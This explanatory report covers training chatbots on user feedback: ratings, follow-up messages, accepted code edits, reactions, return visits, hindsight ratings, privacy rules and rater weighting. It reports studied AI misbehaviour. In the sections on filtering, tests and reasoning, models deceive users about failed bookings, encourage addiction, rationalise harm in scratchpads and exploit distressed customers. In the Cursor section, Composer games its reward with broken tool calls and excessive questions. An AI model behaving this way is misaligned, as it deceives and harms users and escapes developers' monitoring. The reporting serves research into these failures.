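Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. They took two public collections of human judgements, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each pair of responses into a good example and a bad one. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. This is probably because the model learned from the safety data how to behave in other conversations, while the therapy ratings still rewarded harm in therapy conversations.

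In the second approach, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything above 2 removed. They also tried using the removed replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples didn't add up when the two were combined.

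In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming false bookings but made it better at talking people out of booking. In a talk called *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter one. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but might never realise that this advice was covering up an error. The judge still let much of this steering through, even though it could see the failed tool call and had instructions explaining that hiding an error from the user was deceptive.

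Therapy talk failed for a different reason. The judge caught most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it let through were much milder, but the model still became extremely harmful. Suppose a user who wants to gamble rates a neutral reply 5 and a faintly encouraging one 6, and the judge lets both through. Training on that difference makes the model more encouraging, and the next round produces replies that are more encouraging still. By the end, the judge was removing almost every therapy conversation, but that didn't undo what the model had already learned.

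For developers who filter training data, this result means that deleting every harmful example may not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of the acceptable ones. A developer could still treat a rising removal rate as a warning. But if only 2% of users were gameable, removing all their conversations would raise the overall rate by no more than two percentage points, so the developer would have to check small groups of users separately.

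Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because after a filter removes one kind of manipulation, the ratings still reward others. After the talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that the developer could leave their ratings out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the trained model can already identify them, but the team hadn't tried it. The team also didn't try penalising manipulation in the reward, the approach OpenAI later took to sycophancy in GPT-5.

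### Why standard tests missed the harm

The researchers then ran three public tests on the trained models. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one. The second checks whether it praises a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences.

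Training on gameable feedback often did not change the scores. Models trained with only gameable therapy users scored slightly worse than the original model, but those trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from it. Adding safety data made the scores more misleading, because the therapy model's scores improved while it kept encouraging addiction.

The tests missed the harm partly because nothing in their prompts suggested that the user could be manipulated. They also measured the wrong thing, since a model can answer quiz questions honestly and still help someone plan a theft. The harmful behaviour also carried over to problems the model hadn't trained on, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings.

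A better test would use the kinds of conversation the model trained on, including those with vulnerable users. Usually only the company that trained the model can run such a test. A commenter on the companion post suggested adding each user's stored memory to the test prompts. The authors thought this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would catch some of the harm, but probably not all.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

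The team also asked a trained therapy model to reason in a scratchpad hidden from the user before it replied. There, it almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, usually by insisting that the doctors were wrong. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning).

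The training hadn't included any scratchpad reasoning, so the ratings had changed the model's reasoning indirectly. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports the same kind of change in five other tasks, where motivated reasoning increased as training went on. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated reasons to reveal that it is manipulating someone. The scratchpads are also poor evidence of what the model was doing, because scratchpad text doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and this model had been prompted to keep explaining its deepest motives.

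### How much can simulated users show?

The most serious objection is that the researchers built the incentive into the simulation. They instructed the simulated overspenders to want approval for overspending. They told the booking assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, although they also forbade it to invent ticket details. Williams and colleagues accept that some of this is unrealistic, particularly a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out well. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it would.

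Their stronger reply is that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users. Some real users enjoy validation, rate an answer before its effects appear, or can't see what the chatbot did. If it takes only 2% of users like this for a chatbot to learn manipulation, the other 98% don't need to resemble the simulated users.

This is persuasive about what users want, but it overlooks that real users rate very few replies, whereas the simulation rated every one. A vulnerable person would have to rate replies often enough, and reveal enough about themselves, for training to connect their ratings with what they revealed. Real developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, which might outweigh the small gain from targeting. The experiment makes targeting a plausible result of heavy training on user approval, but it can't establish how much weight a developer could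 safely give that approval.

Harm also increased after training in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, so the result isn't unique to Llama. Another limitation is that all of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might retain its safety training better, or it might be better at spotting vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce more harm than one or two turns had.

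They decided against an experiment with real users because it would be expensive and, in settings like therapy, possibly unethical. They mention a 2023 case in which a man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot made by Chai Research, a company that had published work on training chatbots for engagement. The published screenshots resemble their results, and they suggest that such training could have been responsible, though the resemblance can't establish that.

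### Evidence from later studies

Data from real users supports the assumption that some people reward harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated Claude conversations, potentially disempowering ones got a thumbs-up more often than usual. This pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't due to one unusual topic. Their data doesn't show whether training on those ratings would make Claude single out the users who gave them.

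Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict real thumbs ratings also rely on clues that have little to do with quality. Users of Meta's social chatbots typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favoured flattery. Approval rates also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so the predictor could score well by recognising the activity. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, which taught the predictor to favour long answers over useful questions. These biases are one reason the team did not use such predictors in its reinforcement learning. They show that real ratings contain patterns a model could exploit, though they are not themselves examples of manipulation.

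In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election task, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception increased even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. This agrees with the booking results, but the audiences were again simulated, and the study concerns models deceiving whole audiences rather than individual users.

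Ordinary commercial models can already use a person's troubles against them. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to sell customers options they wouldn't otherwise recommend. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but with it, the model cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

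Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries in this way. The researchers tested nine open models with matched messages, such as "money is extremely tight" and "money is not an issue". The sales instruction increased exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But it increased exploitation less for customers who said they didn't understand the subject than for those who understood it. The recent model GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

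A company's instruction caused this behaviour, so the study isn't a replication of Williams and colleagues' experiment. It does suggest that a model can already exploit vulnerable people, and that training on approval would only have to teach it when doing so wins approval.

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to spot exploitative replies. The models averaged at most 62% accuracy on a test where guessing would get 50%. Smaller models trained specifically for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't trained on. A developer who filters user feedback would therefore do better with a detector trained for the task than with the general-purpose judge that Williams and colleagues used, but would still miss many cases.

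Other defences have similar limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says most attempts to train models out of manipulation have had mixed success, and warns that rewarding truthful answers can instead favour deception that is harder to detect. Tests have become more direct. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on questions of health, finance and public policy. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs and decisions, with real stakes. A developer could run such a test before and after training on user feedback, and report the results separately for the people most likely to be vulnerable.

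## Which other signals from users can a developer learn from?

A thumbs rating reduces a user's opinion of a reply to one click, often before the user has acted on the reply. Developers can also learn from what users write next, whether they keep what the chatbot made, and whether they come back. Some of these signals are far more plentiful than ratings, but each measures something slightly different from answer quality.

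| Signal | What it measures | How often a developer gets it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | What the user wanted changed | Often, especially in long conversations | The user may be wrong or may have changed their mind |
| Accepted or kept output | Whether the user found it usable | Almost every time, in a code editor | Users keep faults they don't notice |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two replies the user prefers | Whenever the developer shows two | Agreement or style can beat accuracy |
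| Emoji reaction | A moment of warmth | Very rarely | People react to encouragement and goodbyes |
| Session length and return visits | How much someone uses the product | For every user | Failure lengthens sessions, and dependence brings people back |
| Rating after the outcome | Whether the advice worked | Rarely, unless the developer simulates the outcome | Some outcomes come late or stay hidden |

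### What people write next

A user who asks for a chart and then types "label the y-axis" tells the developer how to fix the chart, not just that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down would. Researchers were trying to learn from such messages well before ChatGPT. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, cites 2019 work by Hancock and colleagues, who used the attitude in people's replies to a chatbot as feedback.

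These messages are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again and gave feedback on the previous answer. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. These figures depend on an AI classifier, and such classifiers make many mistakes. When Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

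Jin and colleagues turned follow-ups into training data by having a model rewrite the original answer in light of the user's comment. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the rewrites over the originals. They also gave the model a short "persona" summarising each user's past conversations, so that it could learn individual preferences, such as for statistics or brief answers.

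An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations the team had held back. With personas supplied, the Llama model won 31% of comparisons before training and 55% afterwards. But a model trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without the user's comment, won 47%, so the comments account for only about a third of the gain. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions, the comments made almost no difference (35.2% with them and 34.7% without).

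The gain also depended on discarding most of the bad advice in users' comments. Jin and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it higher than the original, and they removed other low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. Conversations from 1,268 people improved the model more than the same amount of data from ten people, so a developer probably shouldn't rely on a few talkative users.

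Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, and fine-tuned small models on the rewrites. For Vicuna, a 7-billion-weight model, trained on WildChat, using the complaints raised the score on 80 short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. But it lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 that the model scored before any of this training. One explanation they offer is that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, and a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

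Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply to this work in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that the comments are useful and that the tests are at fault. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant an error in each. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts from a database, so the command would delete every account. They then asked a large and a small model to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. They repeated the exercise with comments from real conversations.

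The last column of the table covers only cases in which the problem was fixed with the comment but missed without it. It shows how often an AI judge, comparing the two revisions without seeing the comment, chose the one that fixed the problem.

| Data and model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with it | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
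| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are convincing. If a capable model can't find an error without the user's help, another model may well miss it when judging, and will then choose the answer with the better style. The results for real conversations are weaker. A revision counted as a fix if a judge that had seen the comment thought it had been addressed, which favours the model that had also seen the comment. Human annotators agreed with that judge only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

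The practical lesson from this dispute is to test whether the retrained model fixes the fault that users complained about, as well as asking which answer is better overall. The developer also has to decide which complaints apply to everyone. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to check for such cases, and it classified only 48% of the real comments as ones that should change the answer for other users.

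Neither team tested what happens when the user's correction is false. A model that rewrites its answer to satisfy a mistaken user will produce a sycophantic training example. The same danger applies to the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which needs no rewritten answer. It shows the model the user's follow-up $f$, recalculates the probability of each fragment of the model's reply, and trains the model to move its original probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ towards the new ones $\pi(y \mid x, f)$. If the user writes "I need that in kilometres", for example, "miles" becomes less likely. Training on WildChat with this method improved results on standard tests without harming other abilities. But if a model gives in too easily to false corrections, the method could train it to state the falsehood even when no user has suggested it.

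### Accepted suggestions and kept edits

Code editors get feedback without asking for it because programmers must decide what to do with each suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains its autocomplete model on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

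$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth making, while one with a 10% chance isn't. The model learns to stay silent when it would probably be wrong, which it wouldn't learn from a reward for acceptances alone. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the file.

Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect users' decisions on it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers were doing a similar amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the improvement was mainly a reduction in distractions.

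Rejections are often harder to identify than acceptances. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's system in which the editor records a rejection if the user does something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends eleven seconds checking a good suggestion therefore counts as having rejected it.

Cursor's Composer model makes larger changes to a program, so the company can also check whether those changes stay in it. In the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report A/B tests of a version trained on user interactions. Its edits remained in the program 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. It was also 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users. These gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error.

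Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer earned rewards without doing better work. One involved the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. A discarded example brought no penalty, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

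Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This problem was harder to spot because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

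Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. That seems right for faults that users can see, such as a program that won't run. But if nobody notices a security flaw, the code stays in place and counts as a success. Users now usually respond to an edit within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as models take on longer tasks, because people will judge a finished piece of work.

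### Choosing between two replies

When users choose between two replies to the same question, the topic and their mood are the same for both, so a developer can learn more about the replies from that choice than from a thumbs rating of one reply. To measure how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's comparisons of helpful replies, discarded one reply from each pair, and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at predicting which of two replies people preferred than one trained on full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

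A company with millions of clicks may therefore gain little statistically by asking for comparisons. The gain could be larger with real users, because their clicks depend more on mood and topic than crowdworkers' judgements do. Comparisons also require people to read two answers when they wanted one. Comparisons don't remove the preference for agreement either, as Chatbot Arena's voters showed.

### Reactions

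Meta chose Love reactions as a training signal partly because the people who gave them were more likely to return. Han and colleagues checked whether new users of the Meta AI assistant were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how much each person had used the assistant on the first day. If the share of first-day replies with a Love reaction was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, which would raise a 40% chance of returning to about 42%. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

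The correlation between heart reactions and return visits is weak support for training on the reactions. People who already like the assistant will tend both to react and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts brings anyone back. Even if more hearts did bring people back, the effect would be tiny. The most heavily trained version raised the share of messages with a heart from about 0.10% to 0.128%. If a rise of ten percentage points improves the odds of returning by 8%, a rise of 0.028 points would improve them by about 0.02%.

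Training on Love reactions mostly changed the model's style. Its tone became more cheerful, and the number of reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it could do little to improve accuracy. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% when the team gave Love reactions a weight of 0.1, and by 16% at a weight of 0.3.

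Training on Love reactions also made the model say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of the original model's messages, 2.0% after training with the lower weight on Love reactions and 2.8% with the higher one. Both trained versions asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies as the original did. In one conversation, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. Han and colleagues suggest counting a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high, which might limit "bye" to places where a goodbye makes sense, but they didn't test this.

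### Session length and return visits

A developer who rewarded long conversations would discourage the chatbot from ending them early, but could also teach it to ask needless questions to keep people talking. Chai Research's work on training chatbots for engagement is an early example of rewarding continued use.

Every user supplies this data without clicking anything, which makes it attractive. But a long session can mean either that someone is enjoying a story or that they've had to ask for the same table six times. The WildChat figures suggest that the second case is common, since most messages after the fifth turn were attempts to get a better answer to an earlier request.

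Return visits avoid that problem but are hard to connect to particular replies. If someone reads 30 replies in a week and comes back the next, the developer has no obvious way to tell which replies led them to return. The person may have come back because a new school term began or a rival service started charging. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than reactions are.

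A deeper problem with rewarding return visits is that people come back for reasons that have little to do with whether the chatbot helped them. The reward treats someone who returns every evening because the chatbot explains their chemistry homework well the same as someone who returns every evening because they have stopped calling their friends.

Good advice can reduce return visits, as an invented example shows. Two chatbots, one candid and one flattering, each advise a hundred people on a family quarrel. The candid chatbot's advice settles the quarrel for 60 people, and the flattering chatbot's for 20. A quarter of those whose quarrel is settled return the following week with another question, and half of those still quarrelling return to talk about it. The candid chatbot gets $15 + 20 = 35$ return visitors, and the flattering one gets $5 + 40 = 45$. A developer who rewarded return visits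 would therefore choose the flattering chatbot, although it helped only a third as many people.

Real evidence also suggests this, though it doesn't prove that it happens in practice. People were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, and OpenAI's sycophantic April update did well on return visits.

Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight more heavily, therefore needs its own measure. A developer could ask people a month later whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice, and whether they had wanted to use it as much as they did. Tracking visits would still be useful, because a sudden fall among people who use a chatbot for work probably means something has broken.

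### Rating the advice after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose having people rate a reply only after they have seen, or read a simulation of, what came of it. The name stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". The argument starts from what an immediate rating contains. Someone who has just received advice can only guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In simplified notation, an immediate rating reflects

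$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s)],$$

where $U(s)$ is how good the outcome $s$ is for the user and $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the user expects, given their state of mind $z$ after the conversation. A hindsight rating replaces the user's expectation with an outcome drawn from the world, or from a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)].$$

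A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more hopeful. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a suitable one is worth 1 to them and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot falsely says that a model has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure this is true, they expect a value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, but the real value is −1. Optimistic words can't improve the television, so they raise the hindsight value only if they lead to a better decision.

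Liang and colleagues first tested this with a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had one requirement and had to ask about it. A larger language model played the customer, talked to the chatbot and chose a product or none. It then compared two such conversations and picked the one with better service, either straight away or, in the hindsight condition, after finding out whether the product it had bought met its requirement. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

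The researchers scored the customer's decision separately from their satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price of the one bought, so paying $2,000 when $1,500 would have been enough scored 0.75. As the model trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the decision score fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the decision score rose. The team found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and course advising.

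They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person rated the service out of 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
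| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row matters most to a developer who relies on clicks. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so an A/B test on immediate ratings would have shown no meaningful difference between them, even though one led to far worse purchases.

The experiment's conditions favoured hindsight, because a single fact determined whether the advice was good and people learned it within minutes. People who bought nothing got no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase would have escaped blame, much as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' simulation did when it talked users out of a trip. The participants also chose from a few set questions and read prepared answers, so the study doesn't cover persuasion in free conversation.

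Training on simulated outcomes can also reward false advice. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a fad diet works, training will reward a chatbot for recommending the diet, and a chatbot built on a similar model may share the error. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no reason to mislead people, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said, but this is true only of exaggeration. Hindsight feedback also seems to reduce sycophancy in general only slightly. On a public test, the model's sycophancy score was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback (lower is better).

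Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but a developer has to wait for them and persuade users to report them. Users who answer a follow-up message a month later may differ from those who ignore it. Waiting also doesn't correct a false belief if nothing in the user's life contradicts it, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggested.

### Matching the signal to the task

Automatic feedback works best for code. A developer can run the program's tests first, then look at which edits programmers kept to learn whether the changes were what they wanted. Follow-up messages help to find faults the tests miss. Someone still has to look for security flaws separately, and the developer should check whether the model is avoiding difficult edits.

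A developer can also check the outcomes of bookings and purchases. The airline's records show whether a reservation exists, so the developer doesn't need to infer it from a customer's thanks. For shopping advice, returns and later ratings are better evidence than a rating at the end of the chat, provided the developer also follows up with some of the people who bought nothing.

A user's correction to a factual answer is a good reason to check that answer against a reliable source. The correction can reveal an error that no model would have found, but training on unchecked corrections would teach the chatbot to give in to confident people. When the chatbot helps with writing, the user is usually the authority on whether a letter sounds like them, so their edits and requests for a new tone are good evidence of what they want, but not of what other users want.

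A developer can't run a test on emotional advice, and the advice often has no clear outcome. Users can reliably report some faults, such as the chatbot confusing their sister with their mother, and those reports are safe to learn from. Heart reactions, long conversations and nightly visits are plentiful, but a flattering or habit-forming chatbot would also produce them, so a developer has good reason to keep them out of the reward. A rating some weeks later would be better evidence, but if the advice was about a quarrel, the rating would still come from only one side. The developer also needs judgements from people who weren't seeking comfort when they read the reply.

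## Whose feedback should count, and how much?

Developers don't get feedback from every user, because some give none and others have privacy settings that exclude it. The developer has to allow for those gaps and decide how far to trust each rater, what to do when honest raters disagree, and how much weight to give approval relative to other evidence.

### Who has agreed to take part

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the policies of six American chatbot developers. All six train on users' chats by default, and most, but not all, let people opt out.

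Sending feedback can override a user's opt-out from training. The table shows the rules for consumer accounts in mid-2026. The sources are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and, for Meta, its statement on training data and Naidu (2025), *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

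| Company | Ordinary chats | Effect of giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train models unless the user opts out | May release the whole conversation for training, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | May train models if the user's setting allows it | May release the whole conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years |
| Google | May train models while "Keep Activity" is on | With the setting off, may release the last 24 hours of chats |
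| Meta | May train models | Meta collects the feedback along with prompts and replies |

Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had switched training on. In August 2025 it moved to an opt-out system, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), though existing users had to make a choice to keep using Claude after 8 October (Anthropic, 2025). Google's equivalent setting was on by default for adults, according to a March 2025 version of its notice. Axios reported in *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) that Meta offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, though users could delete conversations to keep them out of future training. Meta's current statement doesn't mention an opt-out.

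People may not realise how much they share when they send feedback. Suppose someone has turned Keep Activity off, asks Gemini about a medical test in the morning, and reports a bad answer about a router in the afternoon. Under Google's terms, the report can include the morning's chat, and human reviewers may read both. A clearer design would show people what they are about to share and let them send only the faulty answer.

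These rules also affect what a model can learn. People who have opted out enter the training data only through the conversations they rate. If they mostly rate when something goes wrong, the developer sees their complaints but few of the chats that satisfied them. Business customers are largely absent too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on their data by default, and Anthropic tells commercial customers that an organisation's owners can also switch off the rating buttons. A developer that relies on consumer feedback will therefore learn more about personal uses, such as homework help and family advice, than about business uses such as contracts.

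Privacy protections can also make filtering harder. Anthropic removes the user's ID from feedback before using it and doesn't combine it with that person's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Both steps protect people who rate sensitive chats, but user-level filters such as PURR require linking ratings from the same person. Replacing the name with a random code would preserve that link but give users less privacy, because a long record can identify someone even without a name.

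### Correcting for who clicks

BlenderBot 3's users clicked thumbs-down about as often as thumbs-up, yet crowdworkers approved of more than 80% of its replies. The public may have been harsher judges, but dissatisfied users were probably also more likely to click.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a similar gap in a commercial system, where 34% of ratings were positive but an estimated 83% of answers were good. The 83% figure comes from a statistical correction, so it isn't independent proof of how good the system was.

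Their correction builds on post-stratification, which survey researchers use when some groups answer more often than others. The developer sorts conversations into topics, estimates quality within each, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings:

$$\bar Q = \sum_c \pi_c q_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is topic $c$'s share of conversations and $q_c$ is the estimated share of good answers on it.

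Suppose a chatbot has 9,000 conversations about homework and 1,000 about relationships. Users rate 90 of the homework conversations, 54 of them positively, and 100 of the relationship conversations, 90 of them positively. The raw approval rate is 144 out of 190, or 76%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, or 63%. The weighted estimate is lower because relationship conversations receive more than half of the ratings but make up only 10% of conversations.

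This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users on the same topic are equally likely to click. Homework's 54 thumbs-up and 36 thumbs-down could come from 5,400 satisfied users and 3,600 dissatisfied ones who all click 1% of the time, or from 8,100 satisfied users who click 0.67% of the time and 900 dissatisfied ones who click 4% of the time. Quality is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the clicks alone which is correct.

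Morandi and Viswanathan found the same problem when they simulated feedback on a public data set, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method was off by only 4 to 13 points when they gave it rough advance estimates of how often people give each kind of rating, but versions without these estimates were off by 22 to 33.

They argue that an operator can get these estimates from its own feedback channel. That seems optimistic, since the channel counts clicks but not the satisfied users who didn't click. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users, including people who never click, to rate a reply, and following up with those who don't respond.

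Training needs a correction too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed. A missing reaction therefore doesn't mean dislike, and different replies have different chances of getting one. The standard remedy is to weight each rating by one divided by that chance. If users rate one kind of reply 10% of the time and another kind 0.1% of the time, each rating counts 10 times for the first kind and 1,000 times for the second. A single careless click on the second kind then counts as much as 100 clicks on the first, so developers usually need to limit the weights, and no weighting can recover the views of people who never rate.

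### Weighing raters by their accuracy

The developer has to decide how much to trust each rating. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, as when several doctors assess the same patients. Applied to chatbot replies, the method starts by treating the majority's verdict on each reply as correct. It then counts how often each rater disagrees with those verdicts and uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each reply is to be good. The new probabilities give better estimates of the error rates, and the process repeats until the estimates stop changing significantly.

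Each rater has two rates: $a$, the chance that they like a good reply, and $b$, the chance that they like a bad one. A thumbs-up multiplies the odds that a reply is good by $a/b$, and a thumbs-down multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. If a generous rater likes 95% of good replies and half of bad ones, their thumbs-up multiplies the odds by only 1.9, while their thumbs-down divides them by 10. Someone who likes everything has $a = b = 1$, so their thumbs-up doesn't change the odds.

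If a rater is equally accurate on good and bad replies, a single number is enough. For a rater who is right with probability $p$, the best weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Rater | Share of ratings that are right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 90% | 2.20 |
| Casual user | 60% | 0.41 |
| Random clicker | 50% | 0 |
| Troll who flips 80% of labels | 20% | −1.39 |

The developer adds a rater's weight for a thumbs-up and subtracts it for a thumbs-down. Suppose a reply is as likely to be good as bad before anyone rates it, and then the expert gives it a thumbs-up and two casual users give it a thumbs-down. It would count as bad under a majority vote, but the weighted total is $2.20 - 0.81 = 1.39$, which corresponds to an 80% chance that it's good. If the troll also gives it a thumbs-down, subtracting his negative weight raises the total to 2.77 and the chance to 94%. His ratings,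 once reversed, are as informative as those of someone who is right 80% of the time.

In practice, giving a suspected troll's votes a weight of zero is safer than reversing them. A troll who worked out that the developer was reversing his votes could do the same damage by voting honestly. And if the suspicion were mistaken, the developer would be training on the opposite of what an honest person thought.

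The rule assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Six casual users who agree have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to outvote the expert. That's reasonable if they reached their opinions separately, but not if they all watched the same misleading video or if one person controls all six accounts.

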